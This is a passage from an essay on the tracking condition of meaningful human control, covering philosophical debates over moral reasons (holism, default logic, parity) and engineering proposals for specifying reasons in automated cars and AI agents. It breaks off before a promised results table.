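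Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by appealing to the purpose of meaningful human control. People wanted it because they worried about responsibility gaps, and they wanted both to ensure that somebody is responsible and to know who. Suppose a weapon counted as being under meaningful human control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. If it killed someone unjustly, this definition would give us no way to find out who was responsible. For the second premise, Veluwenkamp cites proponents of the account, such as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who write that identifying the people who have the reasons helps determine who controls a system and to what extent.

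To see why he accepts the third premise, imagine a self-driving car with an operator and a designer. We want to find the responsible person by asking whose reasons the car tracks. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator's reason to avoid a collision is also the designer's, so the answer is "both" or "neither". Motivating reasons don't have this problem, because a belief or a desire always belongs to somebody.

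A utilitarian could reply that people who share a reason may not all have the opportunity to act on it. If a child runs into the road and only the operator can brake, it seems natural to hold the operator responsible. The reply is true, but it singles her out by her position and abilities, not by the reasons the car tracks. Position and abilities fall under the tracing condition, which concerns what the people who design or use a system can understand and do.

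Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward:

- **Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral.** This is costly, because it rules out many versions of consequentialism.
- **Define tracking in terms of motivating reasons.** This is compatible with every moral theory, but the condition then loses the support of the theories of responsibility and needs another justification.
- **Stop using tracking to decide who is responsible.** A system would have to track the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them, and the tracing condition alone would identify the responsible people. Veluwenkamp finds this option the most plausible.

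The choice affects what designers have to specify. With motivating reasons, they choose whose reasons count and then find out what those people believe and want. With agent-relative normative reasons, they still choose whose reasons count, but then have to decide what those people have reason to do. If tracing alone settles responsibility, designers may not need to say whose reasons the system tracks, but they still have to decide what counts as a reason.

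### Asking people and taking a position

Researchers can learn about people's motivating reasons by asking them and watching what they do. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes the tracking condition as responsiveness to "the reasons provided by human agents for their decisions". *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with behavioural measures to study how far drivers of partially automated cars experience meaningful human control. For AI agents that prepare changes to software already in use, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a "tracking interview" whose questions include what users believe the agent may modify.

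Such methods can go wrong, because people misreport their motives and change their minds, but an interviewer can correct a mistake about a person's motives by learning more about that person. Specifying normative reasons, however, means taking a moral position, and more data about people's attitudes doesn't remove the need for one. Suppose a perfect survey finds that nine out of ten drivers are happy to pass a cyclist at a distance of half a metre. The designer of an automated car now knows what drivers think, but not whether half a metre is enough. If she adopts the majority's view, she takes the position that drivers' opinions settle how much danger cyclists should face. If she asks the cyclists too, she has to decide how much weight to give each group.

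The tracking interview has the same gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains tracking in terms of "relevant and justified reasons or expectations". An interview can show what users expect, but not whether their expectations are justified.

Attitudes matter more if reason internalists are right that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. Interviews might then get us closer to normative reasons. But as Veluwenkamp notes, some internalists mean the motivations that people would have in an idealised condition, and nobody can interview them in that condition. Internalists who mean people's actual motivations may have to accept that a thoroughly bad person has no reason to be good.

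Choosing motivating reasons still requires some moral judgement. Kozlovski suggests that a car could follow its passenger's instructions about the destination but ignore his goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. An interviewer could discover this goal and an engineer could easily encode it. The car should ignore it because it isn't a relevant moral reason, and somebody has to make that judgement. Still, this requires less moral theory than the normative reading, because designers only have to decide which of people's actual motives a car may act on, not work out everything that people ought to do.

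### The unlawful commander

A good test of both readings is the case of a commander who knowingly makes an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say her weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her "(wrong) relevant moral reasons".

This verdict makes sense if tracking is about motivating reasons. The commander wants a military advantage and believes the attack will secure it. If she didn't, she wouldn't launch the weapon, and it wouldn't attack. To specify her reasons, an engineer would need little more than her orders.

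The verdict is hard to defend if the reasons are normative. If the attack would excessively harm civilians at the target, that is a normative reason to hold fire, but the weapon would attack anyway. It is also unclear what a "wrong" normative reason could be, since a consideration that does not count in favour of the attack is not a normative reason for it. Perhaps the military advantage is a pro tanto reason, one with some force that other reasons can outweigh, and the commander would be wrong to act on it because the harm to civilians outweighs it. But then the weapon tracks one reason and not the balance of reasons, and almost any weapon that is useful to somebody could pass a test that requires only this.

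Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach the opposite verdict on weapons that start attacks on their own, since those weapons cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. The two verdicts are consistent if the soldiers using those weapons want to obey the law and the commander does not. But together they have the odd consequence that a weapon incapable of complying with the law could come under meaningful human control because its users stopped caring about the law.

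The normative reading avoids this consequence, but it implies that the commander is not responsible for the attack, when she clearly is. On that reading, people are responsible only when the weapon tracks normative reasons, and this weapon does not. One could answer that Fischer and Ravizza require only a capacity to respond to good reasons. The commander differs from the addict because she might have called off the attack if, say, her own troops had been near the target. She and the weapon together may therefore be responsive enough. But then all of the responsiveness comes from her, and the condition demands almost nothing of the weapon's design.

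Veluwenkamp's preferred option handles the case better. The weapon fails the tracking condition, and the commander is responsible because she satisfies the tracing condition. We can then say that the weapon was unfit for the attack and that she is to blame for using it. But we have to give up the 2018 claim that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals, at least when the balance of reasons is against those goals. Somebody would also have to specify when harm to civilians becomes excessive.

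### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues accept that tracking should be about normative reasons, but they still want tracking to help determine who is responsible. They reply to Veluwenkamp that people who delegate tasks to AI agents do so in particular roles. The research leader in their example supervises students, belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules and has obligations to a funder. Following the philosopher Michael Hardimon, they hold that such roles give people obligations that do not come from a contract. The research leader has a reason to make time for these students because she is *their* supervisor.

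Baum and colleagues argue that the norm of confidentiality enters her normative agenda (the document that sets out the terms of the delegation) through her roles, even if the norm ultimately rests on reasons that everyone has. They call the reasons in the agenda agent-relative "by construction". A system that tracks them is tracking her reasons, so she is the one who has to answer for what it does.

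Roles also make specification easier, since many obligations come with a role before anyone writes them down. But they do not remove the need for moral judgement. A student may need urgent help on the day the funder expects a report. The leader may also have stricter views about confidentiality than her institution, and would then have to decide which standard the agent should follow. Some roles require people to do things they shouldn't do, and Baum and colleagues accept that role-based reasons are not absolute.

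The unlawful commander has a role too, and as an officer she has a duty to obey the laws of war. If the relevant reasons are the ones her role gives her, her weapon fails the tracking condition even though it did what she wanted. So a specification based on roles can differ from one based on what the person in that role says she wants.

The reply works best when only one person has the role. Suppose two people supervise the same students and share an AI agent. Their role gives both of them the same reasons, so we cannot tell which of them is responsible by asking whose reasons the agent tracks. This is Veluwenkamp's problem on a smaller scale. Some moral reasons also do not seem to depend on a role. If John had been walking past the wreck, he would still have had a reason to help.

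Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their reply covers only systems that track the reasons of a person with the relevant roles. They set aside deployments in which several people share oversight, systems of AI agents that negotiate with one another, and delegation by an institution. These exclusions matter because the cases that started the debate about responsibility gaps often involve many people and organisations. In the case of Elaine Herzberg, one could list what each candidate for blame, from the test driver to the legislators, owed a pedestrian because of their role, but somebody would still have to decide whose obligations the car should have tracked.

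## Why moral reasons are hard to list completely

Even if everyone agreed that an automated system should track one particular person's normative reasons, a complete list of those reasons would have to cover every consideration that could bear on the system's behaviour. Many philosophers think that nobody could finish such a list, and some think that even a finished list would not always determine what the system should do.

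### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of holism about reasons, the view that a feature which favours an action in one case may count against it in another. He gives an example about belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If something looks red to a person, she normally has a reason to believe it is red. But if she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red look is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The drug reverses the original reason rather than adding a second one that outweighs it. Dancy thinks reasons for action behave in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour for somebody protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

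This is a problem for a list because each entry is supposed to state what a consideration does in general. An entry could be an absolute principle, such as that breaking a promise is always wrong overall. Dancy objects that absolute principles rule out real conflicts between reasons, since two principles that gave opposite verdicts on the same action could not both be true. An entry could instead be a contributory principle, such as that breaking a promise always counts against an action, though other considerations may outweigh it. W. D. Ross based his 1930 theory of duty on contributory principles, and they are the natural model for a list of weighted reasons. But Dancy doubts them too. He imagines someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises. It is at least unclear whether her next promise gives her the usual reason to keep it.

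Whoever writes the list can reply by adding exceptions. A promise counts as a reason unless the promised act is immoral or somebody extracted the promise by force. Dancy says that this process "has no obvious stopping point", although he allows that people may eventually run out of counterexamples. He also objects that the resulting entry is no longer a reason. The absence of force is an enabling condition, without which the promise would not be a reason, but it does not itself count in favour of keeping the promise. The long entry therefore only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it. That objection matters to a philosopher who wants to know what reasons are. An engineer would be satisfied with the guarantee, but she can't tell when she has it, because she may have failed to think of the next counterexample.

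John McDowell argued in 1979 that moral competence is not a matter of applying principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), by Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, quotes his description of the person who knows what to do as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". McDowell claims that no set of moral principles captures everything such a person knows, though he does not deny that there are moral principles. He draws on Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, which suggest that nobody's grasp of a concept consists entirely in knowing rules for its use. If that is right, it applies to "cyclist" as much as to "cruel", yet engineers have trained machines to detect cyclists by giving them examples. So McDowell's argument is a reason to doubt that moral reasons can be specified by a list, but not obviously a reason to doubt that they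 can be specified by cases people have judged.

A moral judgment may have rules behind it even when we see the answer at once. Ridge and McKeever point out that we can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar has rules.

Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, also deny that holism makes a list impossible. A fact might count for an action in one case and against it in another, but in a regular way. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour only if both the happiness and the way of obtaining it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise has no weight. The force of happiness then varies from case to case, but a single principle determines how it varies. Dancy replied that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents".

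McKeever and Ridge also give a positive argument, which starts from the premise that wise people judge well in situations they have never met. They think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of conditions strengthen or cancel them in regular ways. Mark Schroeder objected that they assume too much about how far practical wisdom extends. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a finite list exists, and such a list can be far too long to write.

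### Twenty yes-or-no features

Suppose a system has to decide whether to act, and only 20 features of the situation could ever matter. Each feature is either present or absent. In the simplest list, each feature has a fixed weight, and the system acts if the weights of the features that are present add up to more than zero. This list needs only 20 numbers, but it can't represent holism, because a feature contributes the same amount whatever else is true.

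The designer can let features affect one another in pairs, by including a number for each pair that the system adds only when both features are present. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Dancy's example of illegality needs only one of these numbers. Let x be 1 if an action is illegal and 0 if it is not, and let y be 1 if the action is a protest against the law in question and 0 if it is not. If these features contribute

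−2x + 3xy,

then illegality ordinarily counts 2 against an action, but counts 1 in favour of a protest. This is the generalists' point in miniature, since the reason changes sides and a short formula says when.

Three features can also interact. That a remark would be funny is a reason to make it, but perhaps not if it would also be offensive. Among old friends who enjoy insulting each other, though, the offence may be part of the fun. Twenty features form 1,140 possible triples, and holism doesn't limit interactions to three features. If every combination might matter in its own way, the designer needs a separate verdict for each one, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 verdicts.

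| Kind of list | 20 features | 21 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 20 | 21 |
| Fixed weights and all pairs | 210 | 231 |
| A verdict for every combination | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |

Somebody who gave one verdict a minute, eight hours a day, without a day off, would need almost six years to fill in the longest list for 20 features. The hard part is the moral thinking behind the verdicts. Storing them in a machine is easy, because each is a single yes or no, and all of them would easily fit on an old floppy disk.

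Generalists and particularists agree that something like this table exists for morality as a whole. Two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a table that paired a complete description of every possible case with the right verdict would contain no mistakes. They also agree that these pairs would not be moral principles, because they would include a lot of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The people who have to check the table would need explanations, even though a machine could follow it without them.

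The last column of the example matters because somebody has to find the features first. In the example from Baum and colleagues, the research leader's AI agent also forwards her unpublished manuscripts. Each time there is a good reason, such as a request from a fellow researcher. But after half a dozen such messages, confidential work has circulated more widely than her norms allow. A designer who had listed 20 features of the individual messages could easily have left out how often the agent had already forwarded manuscripts.

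Selim Berker has argued that particularists must deny that any finite formula takes us from the reasons in a situation to the overall verdict. With 20 yes-or-no features such a formula always exists, because a table listing the verdict for every combination of features is one. So for particularists to be right, the features that matter must be impossible to list or come in infinitely many degrees. Arithmetic can't settle whether they are right, but it does show that people can accept holism without having to specify a million verdicts, and that the number needed depends on how many features interact in the setting where the system will work.

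### The secretary and the journalist

We can shorten a list of moral reasons by leaving the exceptions unstated. The philosopher Richard Holton suggested in 2002 that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it". On this view, an action is wrong if it is a lie and that's it, meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. But anyone who applies the clause has to know that no other principle does, and this seems to require the whole list again. Logicians have a more practical version, in which a rule applies unless something already in the system defeats it.

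The research leader's agent works as her secretary and handles dozens of items an hour. By default, it declines unsolicited media requests, as researchers are generally free to do. But if a request comes from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist, declining is no longer permissible, according to Baum and colleagues.

Ordinary deductive logic is awkward here because it is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. If the agent declines every unsolicited media request, it declines each one no matter who sent it. If the research leader adds that the agent never declines a collaborator's request, the two rules contradict each other when a collaborator sends an unsolicited media request, and she has to rewrite the first rule.

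Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, uses a logic in which new information can remove a conclusion. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's later book of the same title, remarks that some of these ideas in logic may still be unfamiliar to many philosophers. Horty's proposal is that defaults provide reasons. A default is a rule that supports a conclusion when its premise holds, but that other defaults can defeat. To encode the example, we need three statements:

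- M: the message is an unsolicited media request.
- C: the sender is a long-standing collaborator.
- D: the agent declines the request.

There are two defaults:

- d₁: M → D
- d₂: C → not D

The arrow means "supports by default". The research leader gives d₂ priority over d₁, and this priority is fixed.

A default is triggered if its premise follows from what the agent knows and the conclusions it has accepted. A triggered default is defeated if a higher-priority triggered default supports the opposite conclusion. The agent should accept the triggered defaults that are not defeated, as long as their conclusions do not contradict anything else it knows or has accepted.

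Before the agent finds out who sent the message, it knows only M. M triggers d₁ but not d₂, so nothing defeats d₁. The agent concludes D and declines.

When the agent learns C as well, both defaults are triggered. They support opposite conclusions and d₂ has the higher priority, so d₂ defeats d₁. No default has priority over d₂, so the agent concludes not D and does not decline.

A new fact has overturned the conclusion without any change to d₁. The research leader can add further exceptions in the same way. If she doesn't want to discuss unpublished results even with collaborators, she can add a default for declining requests about those results and give it priority over d₂. Baum and colleagues seem to go too far in claiming that no fuller specification of the original default could have anticipated the collaborator, since adding "unless the sender is an old collaborator" would have been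 enough. But she could not have anticipated every such fact, and with this logic she can deal with each one when she thinks of it.

The example also partly helps explain holism. In the second case, M is still a reason to decline, but a more important reason defeats it. In Dancy's drug example, an object's looking red is no longer a reason to believe that it is red. Horty therefore adds a way for one default to exclude another, and uses the theory to examine Dancy's argument for particularism. If a fixed set of defaults can generate reasons that depend on context, holism by itself does not rule out general principles.

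The logic takes as given which messages M and C apply to and what the agent knows about them. Someone still has to decide which messages the letters cover. Suppose a former co-author of the research leader now works for a magazine and writes to her about a project they once discussed over dinner. It is not obvious that this is a media request, or that it is unsolicited. The agent may also fail to recognise the sender. Then C is not among the things it knows, so it correctly derives D and declines, but it fails to track the research leader's reason to reply, which she had whether or not the agent knew about it.

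The other is the priority between the two defaults. If neither had priority, the logic would allow two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which the agent declines and one in which it doesn't, without determining which one to adopt. The research leader decides that collaboration matters more than her wish to avoid journalists. Horty also considers priorities that are themselves open to argument, but somebody still has to supply the relevant considerations.

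Fixed priorities also don't let two less important considerations together defeat a more important one, because the definition above requires a single default to defeat it. For example, the sender might be a former student rather than a collaborator, and her article might be about a public health emergency. Perhaps neither fact alone would be enough to make the research leader reply to a journalist, but both together would. The leader would then need a separate default for the combination, and if many combinations matter like this, her list starts to resemble the million-line table.

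### When the reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski raises a problem that would remain even if the list were complete. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends on how the reasons for each option compare by some standard, such as tastiness or well-being. If one option is better, a rational person chooses it, and if two options are equally good, she can toss a coin. But he thinks that very often neither option is better and the two are not equally good, which he calls reasons underdetermination.

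Kozlovski's main example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and neither career is better. Raz says nobody could seriously suggest that the two have exactly the same value. Philosophers often defend such claims with the small-improvement argument, which Kozlovski does not set out. Suppose the legal career paid slightly more. The improved legal career would be better than the original one. If the original were exactly as good as the clarinet career, the improved one would have to be better than the clarinet career too. But a small pay rise does not seem to settle the choice, so the two original careers were not equally good.

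Ruth Chang says that such options are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par can still be compared. Kozlovski distinguishes this from incommensurability, meaning the lack of a common unit of measurement. Justice has no unit, for example, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

A single weighted sum cannot represent careers that are on a par. Suppose a system gives each option a total score V and counts one option as better than another exactly when its score is higher. Since neither of the original careers is better,

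V(law) = V(clarinet).

The pay rise improves the legal career, so

V(improved law) > V(law) = V(clarinet).

The system therefore has to rank the improved legal career above the clarinet, which we denied. Choosing different weights does not help, because the argument applies to any method that gives each option a single number.

Using a range of weights can work better. Suppose we score the careers out of ten for security and for creative fulfilment. Law gets 8 and 2, the clarinet gets 2 and 8, and the better-paid legal career gets 8.5 and 2. If security has a weight of 0.6 and fulfilment 0.4, the totals are 5.6 for law, 5.9 for the better-paid legal career and 4.4 for the clarinet. If we swap the weights, the totals are 4.4 for law, 4.6 for the better-paid legal career and 5.6 for the clarinet. If one option counts as better only when it scores higher on both weightings, the better-paid legal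 career is better than the original, but neither is better or worse than the clarinet.

The argument works only if we are right that the pay rise changes nothing. Some philosophers think that one career may be slightly better and we cannot tell which. A weighted sum could then be correct, though nobody would know the right weights. Others think that "better" is vague in these cases. Kozlovski describes one response, called precisification, which is to arbitrarily pick one acceptable way of making the standard precise, such as one of the two weightings above. Chang rejects this. She thinks that a person can commit herself to one career, and that doing so gives her a new reason to choose it and partly makes her who she is.

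Kozlovski concludes that existing proposals for the tracking condition leave the problem unsolved. If a system tracks only normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp recommends, those reasons may still not settle a choice such as that between a career in law and one playing the clarinet. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed setting explicit moral limits on the situations in which a system operates. Judging a passenger's destination might then fall outside a car's role, even if he is going to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. The car would have fewer reasons to weigh, but those that remain can still leave a choice unsettled.

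Kozlovski also criticises the proximal-distal scale, because he takes it to assign each reason a numerical value, for which there may be no unit. This criticism is less convincing, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio need only the order of the reasons, and ordering doesn't require a unit. But his wider worry remains, because their algorithm gives priority to more distal reasons whenever there is a conflict, so it can produce a definite answer even when the reasons don't support one.

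In one of Kozlovski's examples, soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages or bad conditions. Some commanders have negotiated with mutineers and others have executed them. Kozlovski finds it absurd that a computer could calculate the best response by weighing justice, expedience, deterrence and reconciliation. More information or computing power would not help, because there are several valid responses and no best one. He thinks precisification or commitment might eventually help with tracking, but he leaves this to future research.

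If he is right, the earlier formal definition of tracking needs repair. It compared a system's behaviour with f(s), the one response that the relevant reasons call for in situation s. We could replace f(s) with the set of responses that the reasons permit, and require the system always to choose from this set. That works for isolated decisions, but an agent could choose a permitted response every time and still behave like the research leader's secretary, whose refusals were each reasonable but mostly affected students. So we would also have to specify which series of decisions the reasons permit.

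Underdetermination also affects the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand the system and accept responsibility for what it does. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A person is accountable if it is appropriate to blame her, answerable if she can explain or justify the decision, and responsible in the sense of attributability if the decision reflects her own values. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons equally permit giving it to patient B. An explanation of the recommendation may be enough for the doctor to be accountable, because she can use it to check that the system did not rely on clearly bad reasons. But to be answerable, she must be able to say why A received the organ and B did not. Citing A's age does not explain this if other factors favour B. If the designers built in a way of deciding such cases, she needs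 to know what trade-offs it makes.

Attributability is harder still, because the doctor's decision may express value judgements that came from the system or its designers. When several choices look reasonable, she may also see no reason to contest the system's recommendation, and so lose some ownership of her decision. Kozlovski concludes that access to a system's reasons is far from sufficient for tracing. Designers could make systems withhold a recommendation whenever the reasons leave the choice open, but if such cases are as common as he thinks, the systems might not be very useful.

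Moral reasons are also hard to list completely when each person has a definite answer but their answers conflict. John Rawls called the sources of disagreement among reasonable people the "burdens of judgment". They include complex evidence and differences in how people weigh the same considerations. Baum and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. Two research leaders in similar jobs could think carefully and in good faith, and still give their agents different instructions about confidentiality. One leader's list might then be complete by their own standards but incomplete by the other's, and more careful thinking need not resolve the disagreement.

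### What an incomplete list can still do

A single overlooked reason or exception shows that a list is incomplete. None of these arguments shows that every partial list is useless. For that, a critic would need to establish something much stronger, such as that the entries go wrong so often or so unpredictably in the situations the system will actually encounter that people would do better without them.

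Even Dancy accepts that some reasons might always count in the same direction, though he denies that morality depends on there being enough of them. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity discusses a weaker particularism on which some considerations change direction and others do not. He points out that a defender of this view cannot appeal to a holism that covers all reasons. A designer would find the view encouraging, because she could start with the considerations that always count in the same direction.

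Philosophers disagree about which considerations always count the same way for or against an action. Roger Crisp has suggested that they come from the virtues, so that an action's being kind or honest always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles with generalizations such as "mosquitos have wings" and "mosquitos carry West Nile virus". We accept both, although the second has far more exceptions. On his view, "stealing is wrong" may have more exceptions than "pleasure is good", and "torturing babies for fun is wrong" may have none. If moral principles vary this much, we can infer little about one from the fact that another has many exceptions.

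A list of moral reasons can omit a reason or an exception to one, and these omissions are not equally harmful. If a reason is missing, the other entries may still be correct about the considerations they mention, although a system that relies on them may misjudge the overall balance. A missing exception makes an existing entry false in some cases. A tester might notice that the list has no entry about public health emergencies, but would find it harder to notice that an unqualified rule about journalists is wrong in the case at hand.

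The harm a missing exception does also depends on how often it comes up. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that the generality of a default reason depends on how things are distributed in the world, which a theory of reasons should not settle. He is discussing whether default reasons support particularism, but the point is useful to designers too. "Decline unsolicited media requests" may be a good default for someone whose mail from journalists comes almost entirely from strangers, but it would be a poor one for a researcher who used to work at a newspaper, even if the two had the same moral views.

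Baum and colleagues use what they call moderate particularism as a working assumption. They think moral reasons depend too much on context to be captured in a complete set of rules, but that an agent still needs some general norms and defaults. They allow that experience could prove them wrong. If people kept revising their agents' instructions across many deployments and the revisions settled on a stable general statement, that would be evidence that the reasons in that area can be codified.

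A designer may have to decide well before then whether a partial list is good enough. If the secretary handles 30 messages an hour for eight hours a day, and its list gives the right answer 99 times out of 100, it will make two or three mistakes a day. The research leader may be happy with that if the mistakes are invitations she would have liked to accept, but if they are confidential manuscripts sent to the wrong people, she will probably go back to answering her own mail.

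## What engineers have specified in practice

Engineers have to decide what to specify long before anyone could finish a list of moral reasons. Most of the worked proposals for tracking come from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and most concern automated cars. The proposals differ in how much moral judgement they build into the specification rather than leave to people.

### Limiting the situations a system may enter

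Car makers state the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain kinds of road and weather. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain, and a human driver is responsible outside them. A 2021 preprint by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposes a *moral* operational design domain, which covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought to use it on nails.

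To specify such a domain, designers map the objects and relationships in the system's environment. They then look for the morally relevant reasons through interviews, workshops and reviews of earlier cases. Engineers also need a way to keep the system inside the domain. Two existing techniques are geofencing, which keeps a vehicle within an area on a map, and flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its limits.

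This can greatly reduce the moral specification needed. A designer who can't say how a car should behave among children leaving school can keep it off the street outside the school between three and four o'clock, which takes only a map and a clock. The car would then track the reason to protect the children rather crudely, because it would also avoid the street during the holidays. A tester can discover this flaw by testing the car on a day without children, but the city may accept it because an unnecessary detour does little harm.

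A boundary is less useful when the difficult reasons come up everywhere inside it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system that scores recorded interviews by applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance evaluations. The employer wants to reduce discrimination, while applicants may want control over how they present themselves. Both reasons apply to every interview, so this system has no equivalent of the street outside the school. A boundary could still rule out using it for hiring, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people should sometimes decide not to use a system at all.

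They expect the moral boundary to stay blurred, because people disagree about moral considerations and nobody can quantify them, and they don't claim that engineers can enforce it as reliably as a boundary on a map. Humans would decide when the system should depart from the boundary and deliberate about whether it had stayed inside. This is sensible, but it makes the moral domain a weak basis for a formal test, since two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same machine.

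Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports a similar approach to weapons by Amoroso and Tamburrini. Each of their rules describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will carry out its task, then states what control a human must have. For example, a rule might let a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles on the open sea while an officer supervises, but require her approval for each shot near a port. Such a rule specifies when the officer must make a moral judgement but leaves the reasoning to her.

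### Turning three people's reasons into numbers

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, do specify reasons within a situation. A car catches up with a slow cyclist on a narrow road, and it can't overtake safely without breaking a rule against using the oncoming lane. They name three people and give each of them one reason. A policymaker wants the car to obey the lane rule, the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. Each reason gets a score between 0 and 1, which works roughly as follows:

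- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays in its lane, and e^(−0.2x) when the car is x metres over the centre line.
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After t seconds at that distance it is e^(−0.2(t − 10)), and it returns to 1 when the car gets further away.
- The cyclist's score is 1 when the car is more than 8 metres away. At a smaller distance of d metres it is e^(−0.2(8 − d)). Once the car has been that close for t seconds, with t greater than five, this is multiplied by e^(−0.2(t − 5)).

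The distances and times come from studies of drivers and cyclists. The number 0.2 determines how fast the scores fall, and engineers can change it.

If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path. In a simulation, a car without this check followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds, by which time the driver's score was close to zero. A car with the check detected after 11.5 seconds that the driver's score had fallen below 0.7. (The published constants give 11.8 seconds.) It overtook through the oncoming lane and arrived after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and the cyclist's scores fell while it was passing, then recovered.

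The check can detect that the car is neglecting somebody's reason, but it doesn't settle what the car should do about it. For that, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, give every candidate path T a total score:

S(T) = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the three people's scores, averaged over the whole path. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each person counts, and add up to 1. B is a "balance" term that depends only on the weights. In the general version of the formula, each person can have several reasons, each with its own weight.

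This example applies these scores to two invented manoeuvres. A car has already spent 12 seconds driving 6 metres behind a cyclist. We compare staying there for the next ten seconds with overtaking during that time. Overtaking takes four seconds, and for simplicity the car is 2 metres from the cyclist and 1.5 metres over the centre line throughout. It spends the other six seconds back in its lane, far ahead of the cyclist. If everyone has the same weight, B is 1 and the total is an ordinary average.

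| | Stay behind | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Driver | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Cyclist | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Overtaking wins easily because all three scores return to 1 afterwards, although nobody's score is higher during the pass than it would be if the car had stayed behind. The law has little influence on the result. If the driver and the cyclist share the remaining weight equally, the car stays in its lane only when the policymaker has more than 83 per cent of the total.

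Suryana and colleagues simulated four paths for a car behind a cyclist, which could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. This is strange, because they describe the small-gap path as showing limited concern for the cyclist, who has a third of the weight. The averaging may explain it, since a few seconds of danger count for little if many seconds of comfort follow. A cyclist might reasonably prefer a car staying behind her for a minute to one passing her at arm's length.

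Other weights favoured other paths, and small changes in the weights sometimes changed which path won. Whoever chooses the weights therefore makes much of the moral decision. The balance term is supposed to stop designers from ignoring anybody. It is 1 when the weights are equal, falls as they become less equal, and is 0 if one person has zero weight. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the published formula gives about 0.40, although the paper reports 0.487.

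A more serious problem is that once someone has chosen the weights, B multiplies every path's total by the same number, so it can't change which path wins. If a designer gave the cyclist one per cent of the weight, every path would get a low score, but the car would choose the same path as it would without B. The designer might see the low scores and choose different weights. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't determine which weights would be right.

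Writing reasons down like this lets anyone check by hand for cases in which a score doesn't match the reason behind it. When the car and the cyclist are waiting at the same red light, the driver's score starts to fall after ten seconds, although he has no reason to overtake. The policymaker's score falls only to 0.82 when the car is a metre over the line, whereas a police officer might say that the car is either breaking the law or not. And the driver supposedly wants to travel safely as well as quickly, but his formula includes only time.

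### Asking a model with and without reasons

Nobody can check a vision-language model in this way. Such a model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It can explain its decisions fluently, but it may make up the explanation afterward. CARE-Drive, a test that Suryana and colleagues published in February 2026, therefore checks whether a model's decisions change when its instructions include human reasons.

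The scene is again a car behind a cyclist. The model gets a simulated picture of the view from the driver's seat and a description in words and numbers. The cyclist is ten metres ahead and riding at 13 km/h, and the car has been following for 24 seconds. The model must choose whether to overtake or stay behind. A double solid line makes overtaking illegal, but a clear majority of the automated vehicle experts the researchers had interviewed about this situation recommended it anyway.

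The reasons also came from those interviews, and the researchers sorted them into 13 categories: safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, environmental impact, social appropriateness, fairness, cultural adaptation, acceptance, interaction, vigilance, continuous control and control transitions. Under its instructions, the model must always put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other considerations against one another using stated principles. So people wrote the list and set its first priority, but the model has to work out what the list implies for this cyclist.

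In the first stage, called calibration, the researchers looked for a model and prompt style that reliably gave the experts' answer. They tried three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano. They prompted each model to decide directly, to reason step by step, or to explore both options as separate branches before choosing. They ran each combination of model and prompt style 30 times on an empty road. The table shows how often the model overtook.

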